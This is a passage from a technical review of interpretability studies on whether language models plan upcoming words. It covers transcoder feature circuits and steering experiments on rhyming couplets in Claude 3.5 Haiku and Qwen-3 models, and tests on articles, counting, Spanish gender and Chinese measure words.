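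### One sound feature or two word features

Two dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well and suggest different units. Imagine an MLP layer whose input contains two numbers, r and t. The number r is 1 where a poem needs a rhyme in "-ight" and 0 elsewhere. The number t is 1 in poems about evening, which always end in "night", and −1 in poems about lamps, which always end in "light". The layer ignores t and outputs r × s, where s is a vector of length 1 that favours all "-ight" words equally. Another part of the model picks the word.

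The first dictionary has a single feature:

z = ReLU(r), with decoder vector s

The second has two, both with the same decoder vector s:

z₁ = ReLU(r + t − 1) and z₂ = ReLU(r − t − 1)

When a rhyme is due in an evening poem, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0. In a lamp poem, z₁ is 0 and z₂ is 1. When no rhyme is due, both are 0. When one is due, both dictionaries reproduce the layer's output perfectly with one feature active at a strength of 1. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for each dictionary, so training could produce either.

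A researcher who labelled features from the passages that activate them would call the first dictionary's feature "rhymes with -ight". They would probably call the second dictionary's features "plans night" and "plans light", although the layer has computed only a sound. They could find the mistake by checking the promoted tokens, because the second dictionary's two features promote the same words.

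Now suppose the layer adds a little information about the word, so that it outputs s + 0.2u before "night" and s − 0.2u before "light", where u is another vector of length 1 at right angles to s. The shared sound still makes up 96 per cent of each output's squared length. The table gives the loss for three dictionaries whose decoder vectors have length 1 and whose activations match the output as closely as those vectors allow before the penalty is applied.

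| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sound feature | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| Two word features | 0 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| One sound feature and a small correction for each word | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The best single feature is the sound, but with room for two features, the best choice is the words. The third dictionary comes closest to how the layer builds its output, but its loss is higher than that of the two word features because two of its features must be active at once. The unit a researcher reports therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, even though the activations are the same.

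### Feature splitting in real dictionaries

Feature splitting is when a broad feature breaks up into narrower ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for question marks, full stops and commas. Ameisen and colleagues looked for feature splitting among "say X" features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features seemed to be less general in larger CLTs. Jacopin used two CLTs, both for Gemma 2 2B. He describes the larger one, with 2.5 million features, as working at the level of words, and he uses the smaller one, with 426,000 features, to steer towards rhyme groups.

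Feature splitting may reveal real distinctions. A model might write "during" in several kinds of context, each with its own mechanism. But splitting may also be a product of training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a set of activations on which a random dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two features. A wider dictionary can therefore score better without revealing anything more about the model.

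Rhyme seems especially prone to this problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionary learning keeps features stable when switching one off leaves the others free to take their usual values. A rhyme sound and a word that contains it fail this condition because "night" cannot be present when its sound is absent. If the result carries over to transcoders, a transcoder may well fail to separate the sound from the word even if the model stores both.

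A milder form is absorption, where the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. An "-ight" feature might activate for "light" and "bright" but not for "night", because a separate "night" feature already covers that case. A researcher who saw only the "night" feature active at the newline could conclude that the model had planned a word without representing its sound, when the "night" feature represented both.

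A smaller dictionary does not solve the problem, because training with too few features can merge things that the model keeps separate but that often occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls this hedging. In the second toy case, the single sound feature leaves out a real difference between "night" and "light". A sound feature from a small dictionary is therefore no better evidence that the model plans sounds than a word feature from a large one is that it plans words.

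*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest overall description of the activations, rather than the one with the fewest active features. In its toy example, splitting features always reduces the number of active features but does not always shorten the description. This criterion gives a principled way to choose a dictionary, but the chosen dictionary may not match the units the model computes with.

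Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand into what they call supernodes. This helps because, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows, when one feature is split into two, each looks weaker on its own and may fall below a threshold that the single feature would have passed. But whoever groups the features must again choose the unit. Putting features for "night", "light" and "bright" into a supernode labelled "rhymes with -ight", for example, creates a unit based on sound that the dictionary did not contain.

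### What an intervention adds to a label

Taken with its activation at the newline, a well-supported label shows that the vector there resembles those in a certain set of passages, and the promoted tokens show what the feature would do to the next word. That is evidence of what information is present, but not of whether the model uses it or in what unit. To test use, researchers change the activations from z to z′ and add the difference to the MLP output:

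Δ = W_dec(z′ − z)

This formula doesn't include the feature's label. In the first toy case, switching off "rhymes with -ight" in one dictionary and "plans night" in the other subtracts the same vector s, so both have the same effect on the model. A successful intervention shows that the vector matters, but the researcher still has to work out which unit it represents by checking whether the rhyme changes or only the word.

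Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention patterns frozen, changing one feature is nearly certain to change the features it feeds directly, so that change alone is weak evidence for a predicted circuit. A more informative test is whether the effect continues through later features to the output as the circuit predicts. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers.

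Researchers also can't tell from a feature's label how strongly it will act. Using one Qwen3-0.6B transcoder, Jacopin injected the main feature for a rhyme group and made the target word 3.5 times as likely. Injecting the feature closest to the target word made it 33,860 times as likely, but its probability was still only about 0.9 per cent. For another rhyme, the broader feature worked about three times better than the word-specific one.

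## Feature circuits in rhyming couplets

In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues labelled features and sorted them into groups before measuring the effects of changing them. Their main poem was the carrot couplet. The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" and the line about the carrot, each followed by a line break. The model wrote the second line by choosing its most likely token at every step, and the team then computed a feature circuit for the final word, "rabbit".

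An important part of the circuit ran through the newline token. The team had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the meaning only at the end of the line.

### From a rhyme sound to two words

The path begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there feed rhyme-sound features, which the team labelled as rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". The rhyme-sound features feed planned-word features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. Those feed "say rabbit" features at the position just before the rhyme, and these raise the probability of "rabbit".

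The circuit therefore represents both a sound and a word, with the sound first. Different features represent different parts of the sound. One group covers words ending in "eet", "it" and "et", which share a final consonant but have different vowels, so this group alone would let the line end in "street". Other features promote words containing the "ab" of "grab", and a group near the end of the line promotes a final "t". "Rabbit" and "habit" fit all of these, which may be why they were the candidates at the newline.

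### Changing the word and changing the sound

To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues changed features at the newline. They kept the second line fixed up to "His hunger was like a starving" and recorded how the model finished it. The table lists the most likely endings they reported.

| Change at the newline | Likeliest endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2%, "crab, it" 2% |
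| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% |
| Suppress both words and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5%, dragon 3% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound and inject "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

Suppressing "rabbit" usually made the model choose a different rhyme. "Rabbit" fell from 81 to 2 per cent, but the rhyming endings still added up to 99 per cent. When the rhyme sound was suppressed instead, the model still named a creature, which fits "like a starving", but none of the four endings rhymed with "grab it". Both results would be expected if the model uses a sound to pick out candidate words.

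When the team suppressed the features for the rhyme sound, the activations of the "rabbit" and "habit" features also fell to less than a tenth of their baseline. The circuit predicts this drop, but a direct effect of one feature on another is weak evidence. Lindsey and colleagues give more weight to changes in what the model writes.

The row with both words suppressed shows that the rhyme sound does not depend on the words. The most likely ending became "crab, it", a clumsy two-word rhyme for "grab it". The team had not changed the rhyme-sound features, and the model apparently still used them to look for a rhyme. It is unclear how often it succeeded, because the endings listed cover only 19 per cent of the total.

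Injecting "ee" gave "chimpanzee", "flea" and "monkey", which fit both the new sound and the words before them. The model might have used the new sound to retrieve "chimpanzee" at the newline, as it seems to have done with "rabbit". Because "like a starving" was already in place, it could also have carried the sound to the end of the line and looked for a suitable animal there, and the experiment does not show which happened.

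When "green" is injected, every listed ending finishes on that exact word. In two of them, the model wrote "like a starving gremlin green", adding a noun for "starving" to describe before the injected word.

All these interventions were strong. To suppress a group, the team set its features to minus ten times their normal activation, or minus fifteen times in the "green" test. This pushes the model away from a word much more strongly than setting the features to zero would. The figure for these tests marks the steering strengths, although Jacopin writes that the study documents none. The figure doesn't show whether setting "rabbit" to zero would have been enough to change the ending.

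### Steering at each position

In another test on the same couplet, the team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token position at a time, measuring the probability of a different last word each time. Only intervening at the newline had any effect.

Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features could only have an effect at the newline, because they are not active anywhere else. Injecting "green" is a more informative test, since that feature can be added at any position. Adding it partway through the second line did not make the line end in "green", so attention heads at later positions seem to retrieve the planned word specifically from the newline.

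Claude 3.5 Haiku also stores other kinds of information at line breaks. Lindsey and colleagues often saw features for harmful requests on the line break after a user's message. They cite other work showing that attention heads that classify sentiment rely on information at commas, and that models store the date of a news headline at the full stop that follows it. Models may simply use punctuation to hold information about the text so far. Without the steering results, the location of the rhyme features would therefore be weak evidence of planning.

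### How "rabbit" leads to "like a"

To see whether the planned word affects the rest of the line, the team computed a second circuit for the word "like". In this circuit, the same "rabbit" features at the newline promote a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". The model thus seems to have chosen a simile partly because it planned to end the line with "rabbit", which is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

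The team also repeated the earlier interventions and let the model rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples for each intervention. The model changed the structure of the line to suit the new ending. For example, when the line no longer ended in "rabbit", the model dropped the simile and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Lines from other poems show similar changes. After a first line about boxes of books, Haiku originally wrote "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". "Hop" and "bounce" both fit a rabbit and appear several words before "rabbit" does. As with "a powerful habit", a representation of the sound alone does not explain this wording, but a representation of the concept could.

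### The test on 25 poems

That line comes from the study's broadest test, in which the team injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Since 70 per cent of 25 is not a whole number, the figure probably covers 50 lines, two per poem, one for each injected word. If so, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 56 to 81 per cent.

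Most of the new endings broke the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The first line still ended in "light", so the model presumably still had that sound available, and the injected word overrode it. A planned word at normal strength might not override the rhyme so easily. The choice of words could also matter. Jacopin warns that results based on one hand-picked feature per condition can vary greatly with the feature, and this test used only two.

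Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The 70 per cent figure does not help explain the other half, because an injected word can steer a line even when the model had no plan for it.

The team reports that feature circuits gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and they expect their choice of cases to be biased toward what their tools can detect. The carrot couplet therefore shows that Haiku can plan a word at the newline, but not how often it does.

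### Whether "rabbit" is a word or a concept

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the planned-word features seem to be the ordinary features that are active when the model reads those words. The "green" feature, which they describe in most detail, fires on "green" in many contexts and on misspellings of it, so it does not depend on one exact token.

They do not report whether the "rabbit" feature also fires on "bunny" or "hare", or on the French "lapin". Without that check, the label "rabbit" could refer to the English word or to the animal. Haiku does have features that represent concepts rather than English words. In the same study, one feature for capital cities is active on words for "capital" in several languages. When the team asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual were active in all three.

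The "rabbit" feature may represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself, as one sample line suggests. For a poem about rain, the team lists "Soft and slow like a timid hare" among its successful "rabbit" injections. A feature for the word alone would be unlikely to make the model write "hare". If the team counted such lines as successes, the share that ended in exactly the injected word was below 70 per cent. But this is only one line, and the words "like a timid" might have led the model to "hare".

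Near the output, the model works with tokens as well as words. Lindsey and colleagues describe a late-layer feature that becomes active just before "rabbit". It lowers the probability of the token "rabbit" and raises the probabilities of the tokens "ra" and "bit". The feature thus distinguishes between two ways of splitting the same word into tokens, which a plan made at the newline does not need to do. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure what the features do.

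### Couplets for the Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in five open Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Using a single model family makes it easier to see what changes with size. They took the first lines from couplets that a larger model, Qwen-3 32B, wrote on 43 topics, and filtered them by hand. This left 985 lines that the models were unlikely to have memorised from existing poems.

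Each model then had to write only the next line. The 14-billion-parameter model matched both the vowel and the final consonants of the first rhyme word about 60 per cent of the time, and at least the vowel about 80 per cent of the time. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". The 8-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that time cannot undo", which matches only the vowel.

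For each model, Hanna and Ameisen computed circuits for up to 100 couplets that it had rhymed successfully. As in the study of Haiku, they started from the finished rhyme and traced backwards.

### A rhyme retrieved near the end of the line

One of these couplets is "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit for "laid" shows little sign of a plan when the 14-billion-parameter model begins the second line. About halfway through the line, features that signal its approaching end become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, which is marked by "end of line" features. The heads bring the features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, and these features stay active until the model writes "laid".

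A circuit cannot show why the heads looked back, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this with interventions. They defined "near end of line" features as those with at least seven of their ten strongest activations two to four tokens before a line break. When they raised these features to five times their normal activation early in the second line, every model above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

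That line suggests that the heads retrieve a sound, because the model wrote three different words from the same rhyme family. If the heads had retrieved one planned word, the model would have been more likely to repeat it.

Suppressing the same features reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20 per cent in every model except the smallest, on couplets that all the models had previously rhymed. Suppressing the "end of line" features at the end of the first line had the same effect. The models still wrote fluent text, so the intervention had not impaired their writing in general.

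To test the attention heads directly, Hanna and Ameisen then picked the five whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the "near end of line" features, and redirected that attention to the start of the text. Rhyming fell well below 100 per cent but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features. These five heads therefore carry only some of the rhyme information to the end of the line, and the rest must get there another way.

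### Steering with vowels and consonants

The Qwen-3 circuits represent "-ayed" with separate features for its vowel and its final "d". Haiku's circuit also builds its rhyme from parts, though at least one of them is a whole ending.

Hanna and Ameisen searched for such features automatically with their rule for sounds, which keeps features that respond to short tokens sharing a first vowel or a final consonant. They estimate that the rule selects few wrong features but misses a fair number of the right ones.

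The researchers then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activations of its rhyme-sound features by −3. They added the rhyme-sound features of a random couplet with a different rhyme at 7 times their original activation. They chose both multipliers by trial and error.

The new rhyme appeared in about 40 per cent of lines from the larger models, and the new vowel in up to 60 per cent. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning. The effect was weak or absent in the smaller models. The 40 per cent rate is fairly high, given that even the best model rhymed only 60 per cent of the time without steering.

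The models had the same 20-point gap between vowel matches and full rhymes before any steering, so the gap gives no reason to think that the vowel feature worked more reliably than the consonant feature. The result also doesn't show whether the models plan a particular word, since any word with the right sound counted as a success.

### New wording that does not prepare for the new rhyme

Steering also changed the middle of the line. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the original and steered lines shared before diverging. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the lines diverged sooner than random sampling alone would have made them. In the two smallest models, steering changed the wording no more than sampling did.

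If the model plans backward, the new wording should lead to the new rhyme, so the model should find that rhyme more often after the steered wording than after the original. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model supply it again while steering the model towards the new rhyme. The model found the rhyme about equally often with either wording.

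Hanna and Ameisen also gave the steered wording to the unsteered models, which returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases. This fits a late look-up, since the unchanged first line still supplied the original sound. With the original wording, the figure was close to 100 per cent. They point out that this higher figure is inflated because they only used couplets the models had rhymed successfully, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the original wording suited the original rhyme better.

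The two largest models showed slight evidence of backward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that such planning is not strong in any of the five models.

### Features for "night" and "dream"

In most Qwen-3 circuits, rhyme-sound features in the second line lead directly to the rhyming word. In a small minority, mainly in the larger models, a feature for a specific word is active before the model is due to write it. For example, a "say night" feature appears before the model writes "in the night". Such features often occur with rhymes that need a few words before them, and Hanna and Ameisen thought they might be plans for a phrase, though not for a whole line.

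They tested this outside poetry. For each model, they took the ten words with the most features of this kind and raised those features to 3, 5 or 7 times their normal activation while the model continued one of 100 text fragments. The fragments were 5 to 15 tokens long and came from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, which they chose because a model continuing a story is probably not planning much of its own.

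Hanna and Ameisen checked whether each output contained the word, whether the text made sense up to that point, and whether the preceding words had changed to suit it. A program checked for the word. Claude Sonnet judged whether the text made sense, and its judgements matched human ones on 80% of outputs. Claude Sonnet was unreliable at judging whether the preceding words had changed to suit the word, so Hanna and Ameisen judged this themselves on 100 outputs per model.

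Some of the results look like planning. Raising the "night" feature changed one story's continuation from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Raising the "dream" feature produced "recurring dream" and "American dream". But even for Qwen-3 14B, only about 10 per cent of outputs met all three conditions. Too much steering could also make a model insert the word where it did not fit.

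Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these features may work by promoting common phrases that end in the word, though they say they are rather uncertain about this. If so, the unit might be closer to the phrase "in the night" than to the word "night". A model that has learned which phrases usually come before "night" can prepare for it over two or three tokens, whereas Haiku seems to have prepared for "rabbit" from the start of the line.

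### Why the two studies differ

In the carrot couplet, Haiku uses the rhyme sound to select candidate words before it begins the second line, and one of those words helps shape the line. In most Qwen-3 couplets, the model retrieves the rhyme sound near the end of the second line and chooses the word then. The experiments also differ in several ways besides the model, so the models alone may not explain the different results.

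| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Cross-layer, 30 million features in all | One for each layer, 163,840 features each |
| Where the team steered | Newline | End of the first line |
| What the team injected | "Rabbit" or "green"; in one test, the sound "ee" | Vowel and consonant features from another couplet |
| Main measure | Lines ending in the injected word | Lines ending in the new rhyme |

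#### Model size

Within the Qwen-3 family, the larger models respond better to a new rhyme, change more of the line and have more features for single upcoming words. Each layer's transcoder has the same number of features in every model, so wider dictionaries do not explain the trend. If the trend continues, a more capable model such as Haiku could well plan whole words. But Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, and a trend across five models is weak evidence about a model from another company.

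Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the trend arises because backward planning is hard to learn. The model must learn both to choose a word and to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. A late look-up is simpler and already produces many rhymes. Training on existing text also gives models little reason to plan, since the text always supplies the correct next word, even when the model's own choice would have been hard to continue from. In reinforcement learning, models must continue from their own outputs, so they may learn to avoid poor preparation. Differences in training could therefore matter as well as size.

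Jacopin steered two smaller Qwen-3 models and found a stronger effect in the 0.6-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. He thinks differences in how well their transcoders were trained could distort any comparison between sizes.

#### Transcoder type

A cross-layer transcoder tends to merge several steps into one, so if anything it should have hidden the step from sound to word in Haiku, but both steps still appeared. The number of features is a more likely source of bias, because a larger dictionary has more room for separate word features. A Qwen-3 model would need about 183 layers to reach 30 million features.

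The Qwen-3 transcoders do have some word features, including the one for "night" and one for "accountant" from the tests on articles, so they could have revealed planned words in at least some couplets. However, "night" and "dream" are very common in verse, and a limited dictionary would probably represent common words first, so the transcoders could have missed plans for rarer rhymes.

#### Discovery rule

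The rule for finding rhyme-sound features excludes any feature that responds mainly to one word, so the main Qwen-3 steering test could only test sounds. The Haiku experiment injected "rabbit" and "green", so it could only test words. These two experiments therefore cannot show whether either model relies more on sounds or words.

The rule does not explain the difference between the circuits. In both studies, the researchers traced back from a completed rhyme before labelling what they found. Hanna and Ameisen also inspected circuits by hand, which is how they noticed "night". Their tests of attention did not use the rule either, and these give direct evidence that the larger Qwen-3 models use attention late in the line to retrieve the rhyme from earlier tokens.

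Haiku may well also check the first line's sound when it completes the rhyme. Having a planned word at the newline does not rule out this later check, and Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. The Qwen-3 models might also follow a planned word, as Haiku does, if a couplet contained one, but Hanna and Ameisen tested their word features only on stories. A test closer to the one on Haiku would inject "night" at the end of a couplet's first line and count the second lines that end in exactly that word.

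## Planned answers outside poetry

Rhyme tests are biased towards sound. Hanna and Ameisen also built several tests in which the meaning of the text determines the answer. In each one, a short grammatical word has to agree with an answer the model hasn't written yet, as "an" does before "accountant".

What a plan must contain depends on the rule for the short word.

| Short word | Example | What it depends on | Is the concept enough to choose it? |
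|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is **an** accountant | First sound of the next word | No |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there **is** 1 | Whether the number is one | Yes |
| el / la (Spanish "the") | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es **el** pulpo (the octopus) | Gender of the Spanish noun | Not for most objects |
| Chinese measure word | 一**只**鸟 (one bird) | Mostly the kind of thing counted | Mostly |

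### Why a concept cannot choose "an"

A representation of someone who practises law fits both "a lawyer" and "an attorney", so it doesn't determine which article the model should write. That choice also depends on how the next word begins, and the next word may not be the noun, as in "a certified accountant".

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of a particular word, but the model could represent less than that word before it writes the article. It could hold the concept of an accountant plus the fact that the word for it starts with a vowel sound. Or it could have learned to write "an" whenever that concept is active, since English has one usual word for the job.

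Kim and Lee's experiments suggest that choosing an article requires little information. They reversed most article choices by changing only the sound component of the model's state. When they removed the sound direction from the token embeddings, a second classifier could no longer tell the two groups of words apart better than chance, so the first sound is close to a single yes-or-no property for this purpose.

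Decoding the coming noun was also much more reliable before an article than decoding the equivalent word at random places in the same kind of text. Both sets contained only cases where the model predicted the two words correctly, so the difference isn't just that nouns are easy to guess. The model seems to represent the word after next more clearly when the next word depends on it. The same analysis worked for Italian "un" and "uno" and for French "le" or "la" against "l'". The Korean and Turkish cases don't test planning, because the word that determines the other's form comes first.

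### Qwen-3 and the accountant

Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions, 108 of professions and 350 of objects, and put one completed example before each, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist". Since 353 of the answers take "a", a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time. They therefore report recall separately for each article, that is, how often the model writes the article when the answer needs it.

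Every Qwen-3 model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 0.8 at 14 billion. When given the correct article, however, all the models, including the two smallest, produced the intended noun more than 60 per cent of the time.

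In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for "an", features for "accountant" feed into features that promote that word, including one for its opening letters, "acc". These in turn feed into features that promote "an". To test this path, the researchers set the planning features to zero in examples the model had answered correctly, and multiplied the same features by five in examples it had got wrong.

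Deleting the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them made it much more likely where the model had failed to predict it. Neither change had much effect on examples that needed "a". Multiplying random features didn't help, but deleting them occasionally did some harm.

The asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default. A model without a plan would then write "a", so removing a plan for "biologist" would not change the article. A correct "a" is therefore almost no evidence of planning, and the case for planning depends on the 105 descriptions that need "an".

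The same intervention worked on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have the connection from noun to article but don't always activate the noun strongly enough. These models had far more planning features active when they got "an" right than when they got it wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases, so its remaining errors need another explanation.

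#### A direct push towards "an"

These results could have a less interesting explanation. The vector that the "accountant" feature adds to the residual stream might happen to resemble the output vector for "an". Some other mechanism would make both "a" and "an" more likely, and the "accountant" feature would favor "an" over "a" without any step in between.

Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only the planning features' direct effect on the output. The effects were much weaker: deleting the features did less harm, and multiplying them made the correct article less likely about as often as more likely. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as the ones that promote "an".

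#### What the "accountant" feature stands for

These interventions don't show which unit the model plans with, because the researchers changed the "accountant" and "acc" features together. The first could represent a meaning and the second a piece of spelling that carries the vowel sound. The researchers also call the first an "accounting" feature in one place. A feature for accounting in general would be closer to a topic than to a word, and the model's use of "an" can't distinguish the two because "accountant" and "accounting" begin with the same sound.

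Deleting only one kind of feature at a time would help show which kind the model uses to plan. Testing synonyms that take different articles, such as "lawyer" and "attorney", would also help. If boosting a supposed "attorney" feature made "an" more likely and boosting a "lawyer" feature made "a" more likely, the features would have to distinguish words and not just professions.

### Whether "an accountant" is one stored phrase

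Perhaps the model treats "an accountant" as a single word that takes two tokens to write. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of "accountant", which would not count as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with their counting task. After "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", the model should write "is 1". The phrase "is 1 cat" is much less plausible as a stored word, because the verb isn't part of the noun phrase and the number comes from a subtraction. They generated 360 such examples. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models always chose "is" when the answer was one, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the two smallest failed.

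In some of these circuits, a feature for the number 1 activates features that promote "is". Again, deleting the planning features made the correct verb less likely and multiplying them made it more likely, but only where the answer was "is". Features for 1, 2 and 3 appeared more often than features for larger numbers. The researchers don't know whether the model lacks the others or the transcoders missed them.

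The reply counters the explanation that the model is recalling a stored phrase, but it also changes the unit the model needs to represent. To choose "is", the model needs only the concept of one, or even just the fact that the answer is singular. The counting task is therefore good evidence that the model looks ahead, but it provides no evidence that the model represents a specific word in advance.

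Stored phrases can't explain all the results for "an". Models also chose between "a" and "an" to suit Kim and Lee's artificial tokens, which no stored phrase could contain. The models could read each token in the sentence they were translating, so they didn't have to come up with a word, but they had to account for one they hadn't yet written in English.

Hanna and Ameisen also used the planning features to steer the models in the middle of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. If the features represented a whole phrase, steering should have produced the article too.

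When the researchers forced the wrong article, the best models still gave the intended noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, as in "a accountant". This too suggests that the noun is separable from its article, although the models may have worked out the noun again from the description.

### Spanish nouns and English features

Grammatical gender in Spanish depends more on the word than on the thing it names. A computer is "el ordenador" in Spain and "la computadora" in much of Latin America, so the concept of a computer doesn't determine whether the article is "el" or "la".

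Hanna and Ameisen tested 411 Spanish descriptions. The planning features they found responded to the target word in English. For "pulpo", that would be a feature active on "octopus", which has no grammatical gender and so can't by itself determine the article "el". The plan at that point looks more like a concept than a Spanish word form, though it could also be the English word if the model works partly in English when it handles Spanish. To distinguish between these, one would have to check whether the same features also respond to "pulpo" and to the word in a third language.

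The models did poorly on this task. Recall for "la" never exceeded 0.6, and even "el", the more common article in the set, wasn't always right. Few planning features were active, and deleting or multiplying them had little effect. The English-responding features are therefore evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen think Qwen-3 may just be weak in languages other than English and Chinese. A model that had the concept but couldn't reliably use it to work out the gender of a Spanish noun would also do poorly.

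### Chinese measure words

Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, roughly as English does in "three head of cattle". Horses take 匹, cows 头 and birds 只. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences, each requiring a different measure word, and again found features for the upcoming noun, such as a "bird" feature in a sentence about singing from a cage.

They then suppressed one sentence's planning features and added those of another. The measure word changed to suit the other sentence's noun in 20 to 52.2 per cent of swaps, depending on the model, and larger models generally did better. Ten sentences give 90 possible swaps, so 52.2 per cent would be 47 swaps.

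Holding later features fixed reduced the effect by only about half, so the direct effect matters more for measure words than it did for "an". The researchers suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a noun feature promotes them directly. This direct promotion requires only a concept, not a word form. They also found few features for particular measure words, although many circuits had a feature that promoted measure words in general.

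### Steering the answer to a question

All of these tests depend on transcoder features and on a rule for picking out the features that represent words. Maar and colleagues used neither. They collected questions with an obvious one-noun answer and averaged the model's activations over the questions for each noun. They then added the difference between two nouns' averages to the model's activations on a new question. This method doesn't require deciding beforehand whether the difference represents a word or a concept.

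The team used ten pairs of nouns, such as eye and heart or elephant and whale, in which one noun takes "an" and the other "a". They steered each pair in both directions, making 20 cases. Each noun had 13 questions for computing the average and 5 for testing. Each pair also had 7 neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" The team changed one layer at one position near the end of the question, most often at its last word, before the model began to answer.

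In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more frequent and shifted the articles to match. For example, steering a question about an eye towards "heart" made "an" less frequent and "a" more frequent. The effect was fairly strong on the neutral questions, especially in instruction-tuned models. On questions that strongly suggested one noun, the target appeared far less often than in answers to questions meant to elicit it. The team thinks the model spreads such an answer over several positions and layers, so changing one isn't enough.

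The article shift is weaker evidence of backward planning than it looks. The two nouns in every pair take different articles, so the averages differ in both article and noun, and the added vector might contain "say 'an'" as well as the noun. The model could then change its article without using the noun. Maar and colleagues also counted nouns and articles separately, so their counts don't show how often each steered noun came with its matching article. A useful comparison would be steering from "elephant" to "owl", which should change the noun but not the article because both take "an".

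The vector doesn't show which unit the model uses to plan either. An average over questions about the ocean contains whatever those questions share, including the broader concept of seas and salt water. If the vector transferred only that concept, the model might be as likely to answer "a sea" as "an ocean", and the study would count "a sea" as a failure rather than as evidence that the model plans with concepts.

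In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to these answers. A head in layer 39 and the last MLP layers contribute more. This suggests that a model that plans a sound when writing verse may well plan something else when answering a question.

### Seven keys, four lost

Maar and colleagues also wrote 80 counting questions for Gemma3 27B, half with the answer 1 and half with the answer 3. One example is "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer starts with "Now there", and the model should continue with "are 3". They steered the model at the question mark from one answer to the other.

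| | Correct answer is 1 | Correct answer is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right verb, no steering | 97.5% | 100% |
| Right number, no steering | 98.4% | 100% |
| Steered to the other verb | 52.8% | 9.4% |
| Steered to the other number | 0% | 9.0% |

Steering had a much larger effect than average on the question about the keys, producing "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. Each answer had ten test questions, so if this was one of them, it alone would account for nearly all of the 9.4 per cent average.

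A model that improvises could produce the same change. It would pick the verb from some cue that the answer is singular, and the "is" it had written would then make "1" more likely. To test this, the team put "is" into the prompt without steering the model. The model never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the number in some way other than through the verb.

This is good evidence that the vector contained something about the answer itself. It doesn't quite show that the answer selected the verb, since the vector could have carried "singular" and "1" as parts that acted separately. In the left-hand column of the table, steering changed the verb to "are" in more than half of the cases but never changed the number to 3, which suggests that such parts can affect the output independently.

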